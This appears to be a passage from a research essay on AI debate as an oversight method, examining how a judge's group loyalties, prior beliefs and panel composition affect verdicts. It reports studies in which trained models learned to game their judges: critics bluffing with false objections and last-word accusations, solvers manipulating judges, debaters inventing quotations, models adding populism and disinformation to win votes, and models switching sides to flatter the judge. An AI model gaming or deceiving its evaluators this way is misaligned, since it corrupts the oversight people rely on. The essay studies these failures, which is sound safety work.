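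Duell and Valasek separated loyalty from this kind of calculation in *Political Polarization and Selection in Representative Democracies*, using laboratory elections among 170 people in Berlin and Florida. They randomly assigned some participants to Group A or Group B. Others sorted themselves into cyclists and drivers in Berlin, or Democrats and Republicans in Florida. Each election had one candidate from each group. Every voter received 2, 3 or 5 tokens depending on the winner's ability, plus a payoff that depended on how the winner divided ten more tokens among three policies. The two groups wanted the same policy in some elections and opposite policies in others.

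Voters chose their own group's candidate 76% to 80% of the time, and random labels produced about as much loyalty as political parties did, even in June 2016. When the randomly formed groups wanted the same policy, so the winner could not favour either, voters would still give up almost one token's worth of ability on average to elect their own group's candidate. When the groups wanted opposite policies, voters would give up about 1.8 tokens' worth. Duell and Valasek attribute about 45% of the partisan voting in that case to loyalty itself and 55% to the expectation that the winner would favour his own group.

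That expectation was correct in Duell and Valasek's elections, but it would make no sense in the school debate, since a debater never takes office. Loyalty that doesn't depend on the expectation could still lead a judge to favor a debater that sounds like a member of the judge's own group. The experiment shows that voters will give something up for a shared identity, but it doesn't show whether candidates would compete by appealing to that identity, because they could not send messages.

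### What an audience rewards when nobody replies

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about eight billion parameters each), to win votes and measured how their language changed. A model read the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote two campaign statements for that candidate. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty voters with different personalities, who each said which statement they preferred and why.

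One training method taught the model to imitate the statement that most voters preferred. The other also taught it to predict the voters' reasons. After training on 1,024 candidates, the model wrote statements for candidates it had not seen, and GPT-4o checked them for populist rhetoric.

| Model and training method | Populist statements before | Populist statements after | Vote share against the untrained model |
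|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred statements | 26.7% | 30.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen, preferred statements and reasons | 26.7% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama, preferred statements | 23.0% | 24.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama, preferred statements and reasons | 23.0% | 25.0% | 54.9% |

In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" without naming an enemy. After training, it wrote that the candidate was standing up to the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. This is close to an identity appeal, because it invites voters to support the candidate out of dislike for a group. Disinformation also became more common in all four cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

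The increases in populism are small, and some of the change could be due to chance. If the 1,024 statements in each set were independent, the largest increase, 3.3 points, would be about 1.7 standard errors. Comparing statements for the same candidates should make the estimate more precise, though. Llama also gained more votes than Qwen even though its populism rose less, so many of the added votes must have come from other changes.

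The competing statements came from the same model and supported the same candidate. Neither was a reply to the other, and no rival pointed out the populism to the voters. The language changed only because training kept what the audience liked. Suppose a share f of statements is populist, and a populist statement beats a plain one with probability w. If the model copies the winners exactly, the share after one round is

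f + f(1 − f)(2w − 1).

A win rate of about 58% would raise the share from 26.7% to 30.0%. If that advantage lasted, ten such rounds would raise the share to about 66%. Real audiences might tire of the language long before that, but the calculation shows how a modest preference could produce a large change without either side retaliating.

Simulated voters may also like populism more than real ones do. *Winning votes and changing minds* (Kollberg, 2025) describes a survey experiment with about 9,000 people in the UK, in which imaginary candidates made populist or non-populist arguments on various issues. On average, the populist arguments lowered people's opinions of the candidates. El and Zou tested only product descriptions on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Some of what a model learns from a simulated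 audience can therefore work on people, but there is no such evidence that its populism does.

### What changes when a critic can reply

In mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic's replies kept the solver from learning to manipulate the judge. The critic also raised the solver's best accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, or 45% of the way to the 77.3% achieved by training with an answer key. The larger benefit was that accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas it declined without the critic. Researchers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training a solver that had no critic.

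The two sides do not seem to have entered an endless arms race. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides improved at first, but after about 40% of training neither clearly gained on the other, and the matches showed no sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared. The 100-word limit on critiques in these matches probably helped, since without a limit the critic had soon won almost every debate.

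Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result from a similar game in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critics learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in strong, emotive language. In a longer version, where the proposer could respond before the critic's final statement, the critics would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then call it incorrect in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

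After the first 50 training steps of the longer game, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy kept rising, probably because training compared several attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still rewarded four times as often as a wrong one. Wells and colleagues show results from only one run of each version and describe them as an illustration.

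They suggest that it might be acceptable for critics to learn bad habits if users only see the proposer's answers. In the school debate, that would mean tolerating flattery in the speeches as long as the right answer won more often than the wrong one. But a model trained in both roles would also learn to flatter, and it might do so outside debates.

Competition can also drive debaters to use more evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters argued about a text and drew more evidence from it as they became stronger. The paper also reports signs that training with two sides discouraged debaters from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. But explicit refutation did not seem to influence the judge's decisions, so debaters may have had little to gain from exposing each other's tricks.

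### Why some critics helped and others bluffed

The table compares what each experiment rewarded with what the models learned.

| Experiment | What earned the reward | Could a rival reply? | Could the judge check the truth? | What training increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements (El and Zou) | Being the statement most voters preferred | No | Voters saw only the two statements | Votes, populism and disinformation |
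| Solver alone (Kenton and colleagues) | Convincing the judge that the solution was right | No | Often, since the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself | Accuracy at first, then fake remarks and other tricks |
| Solver and critic (Kenton and colleagues) | Winning the judge's votes | Yes, the critic replied once | Often, as above | Accuracy, and objections to nearly every solution |
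| Proposer and critic (Wells and colleagues) | Winning the judge's verdict | Yes, but the critic spoke last | Less often for the weaker judge; almost always, at first, for a stronger one | Accuracy, and false objections |

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's bluffing on its incentives, since it had the last word and gained only when the judge rejected the solution. But the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had the same incentives and mostly pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, so something else must have made honest criticism more rewarding there.

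One likely difference is the number of real errors the critic could find. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer could already solve most of the problems, so a critic that objected only to real mistakes would have lost most debates. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and about a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at peak accuracy, so their critic could win a fair number of debates this way.

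The judge's ability also mattered, since the critic invented quotations after Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. But a good judge is not a complete defence. Wells and colleagues also tried a judge as capable as the debaters. Its verdicts were almost perfect at first, but it too came to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly.

Their post suggests that researchers could heavily penalise a critic when the proposer shows that an objection is false, or make both sides submit their final statements at the same time. In the school debate, simultaneous statements would prevent the repair debater from making a last accusation that nobody can answer. But they would also prevent anyone from exposing an identity appeal in the last statement, so debaters would probably save their flattery for the end. Researchers could tell the judge to ignore any new appeal made there, but he may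 find that hard.

A fixed critic might avoid the problem, since it would never learn to bluff or flatter. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that improving only the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. It also found that extra rounds of debate reduced judge hacking. But in early trials by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic.

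The methods may explain the disagreement. Gould and colleagues imitated training by having a model write several versions of a speech and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Wells and colleagues point out that this method finds only tricks the model already produces occasionally, while real training can gradually develop new ones. The method may therefore underestimate both how useful a trained critic could become and how far two trained debaters would escalate.

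### What a word limit restrains

Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a growing penalty for going over. All three limits stopped the critic from winning through length alone, but at 150 words it became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. Wells and colleagues' looser cap of 768 tokens per speech, very roughly 600 words, did not stop their critics from learning to win with harsh language.

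A short length limit discourages verbosity more than identity appeals, which need few words. "Heat pumps are for city folk" is six words long, and in the earlier examples it moved the judge's log-odds by 0.5. The reply about the village fitter and the boiler's last two winters took 24 words and moved them by 0.75. The jibe was therefore nearly three times as effective per word, so a debater that has to cut its speech would do better to drop the engineer's estimate than the jibe.

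These numbers are invented, and a judge would probably tire of repeated jibes. But the example shows how a word limit could cut evidence faster than flattery. The limit also leaves debaters less room to expose each other's appeals, because explaining how a remark works usually takes more words than making it.

Any restraint on identity appeals would have to target them directly. For example, a separate model could delete any clause that mentions the judge's group without giving a reason, or researchers could reduce a debater's reward for including one. Debaters would then have an incentive to find wording that escapes detection, as politicians turned to coded language once open appeals became unacceptable. The filter could also delete relevant facts, such as who would pay most for the heat pumps.

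### From mathematics to a loyal judge

The results on mathematics may overstate how well debate works. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer to check, an AI judge may be much less able to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering. This warning probably applies to the boiler question too, because although one answer is better, nobody will know which for years.

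Identity appeals may also be easier to learn than good arguments. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the solver without a critic did worse on new problems, but what it had learned about pleasing the judge carried over better than its mathematical skill. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A loyal judge might likewise have the same weakness in every debate. A debater can call almost anything a city fashion, but the fact that a boiler will last two more winters doesn't help in a debate about a bridge.

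Showing the judge two answers side by side does not solve this. Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver without a critic, by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, although the researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. El and Zou's voters also compared two statements without hearing a reply. Hearing both sides can help a judge when the debaters are not learning from his verdicts, but it may not protect him when they are.

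Instructions to the debaters probably matter less than what the judge rewards. El and Zou's models became less truthful despite their instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers learned in training to solve the problems correctly because correct solutions won more often. Whatever its instructions, a debater would probably learn to make identity appeals if the judge liked them and to stop if he consistently marked them down.

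A debater that learns to win by exposing its rival's identity appeals could start making false accusations once real appeals become rare. Suppose that 40% of the repair debater's speeches contain an identity appeal, and that the rate falls to 5% after the heat-pump debater learns to expose them. The heat-pump debater can then return to the evidence about the boiler, or it can start calling innocent remarks flattery, much as the critics reported false errors when they ran short of real ones. Which of these it learns depends on whether the judge can tell a false accusation from a true one.

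## What if one answer suits the judge's identity better from the start?

Even when the rules of the school debate are the same for both debaters, the repair debater can have an advantage because repair fits the judge's loyalties from the start. In the log-odds model, the judge's lean lowers the better case's chance of winning even if both debaters keep to the evidence.

The repair debater can benefit from the judge's loyalties while talking only about the price of parts, so the heat-pump debater has no identity appeal to expose. If it says, "You only like that idea because of where you come from," it accuses the judge rather than its opponent, and he may well take offence. Irving and colleagues' instruction to punish misleading behaviour doesn't help, since the repair debater hasn't misled anyone.

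How much the judge's lean distorts training depends on who chooses the answers. If researchers assign them, and training compares several speeches for the same answer, a constant lean helps every speech for repair equally and doesn't change which one scores best. But in the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers, so a model trained on this judge's verdicts would learn to choose repair.

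Some models choose the side that suits the judge without any debate training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave four models 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions and recorded which answer each preferred. They then described a judge whose character conflicted with that preference and asked the model which side it wanted to argue. If a model put duty above revenge, for example, they told it the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the answer the judge would like, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. Two of the four switched more often when they expected an opponent and the other two switched less often, so expecting an opponent did not reliably discourage switching.

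### Why more evidence may not help

Loyalty can also affect how a judge weighs the evidence. Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already believes and to find fault with the rest. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Each camp found the study on its own side more convincing, and after reading both, people tended to say they held their original view more strongly. The judge of an AI debate is in a similar position because he reads a case for each answer.

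Biased assimilation and a fixed lean have different effects as a debate gets longer. Suppose each round adds evidence worth 2 for heat pumps and 1 for repair. One judge weighs the evidence fairly but starts with a lean of 0.7 towards repair. Another starts with no lean but counts evidence for heat pumps at 40% of its value. The table gives the chance that heat pumps win.

| Rounds of evidence | Judge with a fixed lean | Judge who discounts evidence for heat pumps |
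|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
| 2 | 79% | 40% |
| 3 | 91% | 35% |

Enough evidence overcomes a bias of fixed size, which is why the biased jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's theorem could still reach the right decision. But a judge who discounts the evidence for heat pumps by more than half moves further from the right answer with every round. This would happen even if both debaters were honest and never mentioned his identity.

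Researchers could correct for a fixed lean by asking the judge for his view before the debate and rewarding the debaters for how far he moves. If he starts at −0.7 and ends at 0.3, the heat-pump debater is rewarded for the whole shift of 1. This method would not correct for biased assimilation, which reduces the shift.

Some public debates already use a similar rule. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) analysed 118 debates in which the winner was the side that gained more votes between polls taken before and after the debate. Winning sides were more likely than losing sides to use topics that a statistical model rated as inherently strong (59.5% against 54.5%). Ratings by people who didn't know the results showed a similar pattern. The quality of the case therefore seems to have some effect on who wins under this rule, although the difference is small.

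### How well a voter's beliefs predict the verdict

Online debates between people give some idea of how much prior beliefs matter. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, a website where two users argue opposing sides in writing and other users vote. Many users listed their politics, their religion and their positions on issues such as abortion. The researchers tried to predict each vote from how closely the voter's beliefs matched each debater's, and also from the language of the debate, including its length, politeness, swear words and signs of cited evidence.

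For politics, they used debates between a liberal and a conservative and predicted which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points to. For religion, they used debates between people of different beliefs, such as an atheist and a Christian, and counted only voters who changed their minds. The table shows how many votes the best predictions of each kind got right.

| Votes | Guessing the more common result | Voter's beliefs | Language | Both |
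|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives, political debates | 51% | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Liberals and conservatives, all topics | 52% | 74% | 57% | 75% |
| Religious groups, debates on religion, changed their minds | 56% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Religious groups, all topics, changed their minds | 57% | 63% | 61% | 66% |

In political debates, the voter's ideology predicted votes much better than any language feature the researchers measured. Language alone could have predicted at most 75% of those votes, because it gives the same prediction for every voter in a debate, and the voters disagreed. Among people who changed their minds in debates about religion, language predicted the result as well as shared beliefs did. People who are open to persuasion may respond more to how a debater argues, though the two comparisons also differ in subject and scoring.

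These voters could see the debaters' profiles, so a liberal may have rewarded a fellow liberal rather than a congenial answer. AI debaters have no such profiles. The language measures were also crude, since a count of exclamation marks doesn't show whether an argument is sound. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) made significantly better predictions about debates on the same website by adding features of how each side structured its arguments. The gap between 80% and 60% therefore probably understates how much the arguments mattered.

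### When one answer has the more widely accepted arguments

An answer can also have an advantage because the judge accepts the kinds of moral argument that support it. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) describes a theory of public opinion in which liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. If the widely accepted arguments favour one answer, discussion should move more people towards it than away from it.

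To measure this advantage for 27 issues, the researchers asked 215 Americans which kinds of argument could justify each side, including the side they rejected. An answer's score is the share of the four widely accepted kinds that a person chose for it, minus the share chosen for the opposite answer. Someone who thinks that fairness and harm support "yes", and that only liberty supports "no", gives "yes" a score of 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Liberals' and conservatives' average scores correlated at 0.92, so the two camps largely agree on which arguments fit which answer, even when they disagree about the answer.

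According to Eriksson and colleagues, earlier work by Strimling's group found that these scores predict very accurately which opinions are more popular among liberals, and also how quickly opinions spread. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes that work, which covered 74 issues. Strimling gives the example of same-sex marriage, where supporters argue from fairness and opponents from authority and purity. Opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly, but it has changed more slowly on euthanasia and on banning pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments.

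Eriksson and colleagues also found that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold the liberal opinion, especially on issues where it had a large argument advantage. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. These survey correlations cannot prove that discussion changed anyone's mind, but an experiment supports the assumption behind them. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both groups, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuaded only conservatives. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* adds that which arguments worked depended on people's values rather than their political affiliation.

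The heat-pump debater has a way to reach a judge whose loyalties favour repair. It can say that leaving some children in cold classrooms is unfair, which even a traditional countryman may accept. The repair debater can call for respect for what earlier generations built, but that will work only if the judge values tradition. With a judge who cares little for tradition, the repair debater has fewer arguments to use, however skilled it is.

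But an answer supported by widely accepted moral arguments may still be wrong. An argument about fairness to the children gives no evidence of how many winters the boiler will last. If repair were the better choice, that argument could lead the judge to reject it.

### Judges with firm views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested AI debate on people who already had opinions about COVID-19. From a pool of 650 people, the researchers chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Each judge assessed several of 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. After giving a first answer, the judge questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

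| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, compare final accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. The two figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

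A lone consultant easily misled the mainstream judges. When these judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Having an opponent in the session protected them. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

It is less clear that debate helped judges reject false answers that suited their identity. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their outlook was not leading them to the wrong answer on most of these claims. Either outlook could mislead people about details. For instance, someone who trusts masks might reject the true claim that cloth ones are less effective. A direct test would separate claims whose right answer suited the judge from claims whose right answer did not, but the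 averages for each group of judges combine the two.

Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those who were more than about 70% sure. If group loyalty makes a judge sure of a wrong answer, debate may be only about half as likely to correct them as it would be if they were unsure.

The debaters rarely tried to build rapport or arouse empathy. Their most common strategy by far was to present conflicting evidence, which they did in about two thirds of cases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about resistance to identity appeals, but it is useful for studying how prior beliefs affect judges without such appeals.

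The study also used AI judges that played people with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human judges. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile, which included politics, and 77.3% when they did not. Knowing the judge's identity gave the wrong side no visible advantage. But these debaters had not been trained to win, so they had not learned how to use that knowledge.

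### Judges who start with the wrong picture

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues made sure that the wrong answer would appeal to some judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics and first asked each judge a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it had only funded research and then given up. The false statement always fitted the false general belief, so misinformed judges had a reason to prefer it.

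Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Neither copy knew what the judge believed. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

| Judge's general belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% (47 judges) | 60.4% → 58.3% (48 judges) |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% (45 judges) | 37.5% → 34.4% (32 judges) |
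| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy most among misinformed judges, although the improvement was statistically significant only for all judges together. After debate, misinformed judges were still right less than half the time, 26 points below the others. Consultancy did not improve accuracy in either group, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The percentages also allow a rough test for biased assimilation, which should make misinformed judges harder to correct. The figures imply that 36 misinformed judges began with the wrong specific answer and 13 of them switched to the right one. Among judges who began with the wrong specific answer despite a correct general belief, 6 of 18 switched. Both rates are about a third. The misinformed judges did worse in the end mainly because more of them started out wrong, which looks more like a fixed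 lean than a discount on unwelcome evidence. With so few judges, though, this test could have missed a substantial difference.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one, to test whether the debate had changed their wider view. Misinformed judges' accuracy was 31.3% on the original question before the debate and 47.9% on the related one afterwards. Judges with the correct general belief scored 73.2% before and 70.7% after. Combined accuracy was 58.4%, not reliably better than guessing, so debate may have corrected specific answers without correcting the beliefs behind them.

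The results with AI judges were less encouraging. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the correct or the wrong general belief, then had it judge the same debates. Debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% for judges given the correct belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% for those given the wrong one. Both groups moved slightly further towards what they already believed, much as people did in the death penalty experiment.

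Consultancy had the opposite effect on this model. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among correctly primed judges and rose from 11% to 21% among wrongly primed ones. A likely reason is that a consultant sometimes argues against the judge's belief unopposed, while in a debate someone always defends that belief, which can preserve it whether it is right or wrong.

Other AI judges behaved differently. When the judges were wrongly primed, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Part of this variation may come from how the models interpreted their instructions, which were to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

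### When the debaters have a favourite too

Two copies of a model usually share beliefs. If they take opposite sides, one argues for the answer both prefer and the other argues against it. They are equally capable but may not be equally persuasive.

In both the debates and the consultancies of Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, all four models persuaded the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, more often when they argued for the answer they had preferred beforehand.

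The advantage of arguing for the shared belief could make the judge more or less likely to choose the right answer. Suppose this advantage is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the evidence favours heat pumps by 1, and the judge leans towards repair by 0.7. Heat pumps then win 69% of the time if the model believes in heat pumps, but only 45% if it believes in repair, because the judge's lean and the model's belief then both favour the wrong answer.

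However, the experiment may not have measured the effect of belief. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing each side, and chose the same answer about 85% of the time. Random verdicts would have averaged about 58%. One answer must often have been easier to defend or closer to the judge's own views. If the debaters shared the judge's views, as models with similar training plausibly would, they would have won more often with the answers they believed even if they argued no better for them.

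In the same experiment, a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments without knowing what their author believed. It usually rated the arguments that went against the author's belief as clearer and more relevant. The models' success with answers they believed may therefore have come from the judge's preferences rather than from better arguments.

Some other kinds of unfairness are easier to remove. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, which researchers can prevent by having both speak at once. They can also balance differences in skill by having the debaters swap sides. But swapping sides doesn't help when one answer suits the judge's identity better, because whichever debater defends that answer gets the advantage.

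### Can factual beliefs stand in for political identity?

None of these AI debate experiments sorted human judges by political identity. Whether their results apply to judges who are loyal to a group depends on how much mistaken beliefs about COVID-19 or supersonic flight resemble beliefs that come with group membership.

A judge's beliefs may predict the verdict as well as the group he belongs to. In Durmus and Cardie's political debates, similar opinions on controversial issues predicted 80.0% of votes, and a shared political label predicted 80.4%. Across all topics, similar opinions were the best single predictor. Jansson and Strimling's experiment also suggests that a judge's values reveal more than the name of his party.

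Predicting a verdict is different from changing it, though. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people would have weak beliefs about them, and the judges' average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. Accepting that supersonic airliners once flew is also unlikely to hurt anyone's friendships. The countryman who votes for heat pumps may have to defend that choice to his neighbours, and he may feel that he has sided with the city. Unlike the judges in the 2026 experiment, he therefore has a reason to reject good evidence.

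The COVID-19 experiment comes closer, because people often held strong views tied to their politics. But it grouped them by their beliefs about the disease, so its results do not show whether liberals and conservatives responded differently. The AI judges are an even weaker substitute, because a model told to believe something does not belong to a group it could disappoint.

Experiments on partisans have had mixed results. Tappin and colleagues' findings are consistent with a fixed lean, but those of Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus suggest that loyalty can override strong arguments when the parties seem far apart. If a debate presents the question as town against country, a loyal judge may therefore be harder to correct than the people who learned about supersonic aircraft.

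Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive topics partly because many of them have no agreed right answer, which makes accuracy impossible to measure. But some political questions do have a right answer, such as whether income inequality has grown over a given period. An experiment could recruit judges from two political camps, choose questions so that the truth suited each camp half the time, and vary the number of debate rounds. If judges got better at accepting unwelcome truths as the debate went on, their loyalty would be acting like a fixed bias, and longer debates would help. If they got worse, longer debates would only strengthen the side that suited their politics.

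## Would a panel of judges with different identities restore the balance?

Researchers could show the school debate to several people with different loyalties, rather than one countryman, and go by the majority. A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes, but it can do harm if most of them make the same one.

### What a majority vote can correct

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic theory in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every judge has the same chance p of choosing it, and that the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a larger panel is more likely to reach the right verdict. For five judges, the chance that at least three are right is

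10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right 98% of the time.

When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If a shared loyalty to country life lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, the majority on a panel of five is right only 32% of the time, and on a panel of 101 only 2%.

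If two newcomers from the city replace two of the five countrymen, and the newcomers' loyalties favour heat pumps so that they are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time. The improvement comes mainly from the newcomers' accuracy, since five judges who were each right 56% of the time, this panel's average, would do about as well.

But the newcomers are more accurate only because heat pumps happen to be the better choice. On a question where the correct answer was the one that appealed to countrymen, the newcomers would be right 40% of the time and the countrymen 80%. The table shows how often each panel reaches the right verdict on both kinds of question.

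| Panel | Truth suits newcomers | Truth suits countrymen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countrymen | 32% | 94% | 63% |
| Three countrymen, two newcomers | 62% | 77% | 70% |
| Five neutral judges | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The mixed panel is about as accurate overall as a neutral one, and its accuracy depends much less on whom the correct answer suits than it would if all five judges came from the same country. This matters in training because debaters facing a single-country panel would learn that the answer those judges like nearly always wins.

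### When more judges make things worse

A single countryman in this example is right 60% of the time on average. Five are right 63% of the time, but 101 are right only 51% of the time, because they are almost always right on one kind of question and almost always wrong on the other.

Secret voting doesn't prevent shared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or even a noisy room. The judges of an AI debate all read the same speeches, so a misleading speech can affect them all.

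In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed using juries of people to judge AI debates. He argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. He calls juries a partial remedy. They help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias the jurors share.

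In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to the problem. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper predicts that when most jurors share a bias, a majority vote will preserve the error and adding jurors will not help.

Panels of AI judges already show the problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models at judging whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. Its formula for correlated errors implies that K judges are worth about

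K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 2.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models from different companies gave the same wrong median answer on 82 of 83 confident errors made by a separate judging model called Jev. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, but if they were wrong, using models from different companies did little to make their errors independent.

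### What happened when people voted

In their 2026 experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 46% and 65%. The two methods differed by only two groups after the debate.

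Most of the improvement came from the debate, since the groups gained 19 points and their members gained 13 individually. Across the three experiments that supplied the members, judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent judges of that ability would be right 63% of the time, which matches the result. Voting therefore seems to have added only a few points, about what Condorcet's theorem predicts for such a small panel.

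The groups also show what happens when most judges share a mistaken belief.

| General belief held by most of the group | Majority right before the debate | Majority right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (36 groups) | 67% | 83% |
| Wrong (36 groups) | 19% | 42% |

After the debate, the two kinds of group differed by 42 points, while single judges with correct and wrong general beliefs differed by 26. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were so few groups, but the pattern matches Voudouris's warning.

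Discussion did not help. In another part of the experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63% before talking and 62% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one answer, their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

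Carro and colleagues did not choose these judges for opposed group loyalties. They do cite a more encouraging experiment on political groups, *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019), in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarised. But debate judges also hear from two persuaders, and they can repeat the persuaders' appeals to each other in discussion.

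### Why discussion helped only some AI panels

Carro and colleagues also gave panels of three or seven AI judges correct or wrong general beliefs, as they had with single judges. The uniform panels used copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge had a persona with a randomly chosen religion, race, gender, disability status and political party.

| Seven-judge panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
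|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 51% | 48% |
| Diverse | 58% | 64% |

The improvement in diverse panels was statistically significant, but the decline in uniform panels could be due to chance. Panels of three showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could also be due to chance.

Conformity probably explains part of the difference. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Requiring panels to agree raised the minority's rate to 54% and lowered the panels' overall accuracy from 49% to 44%.

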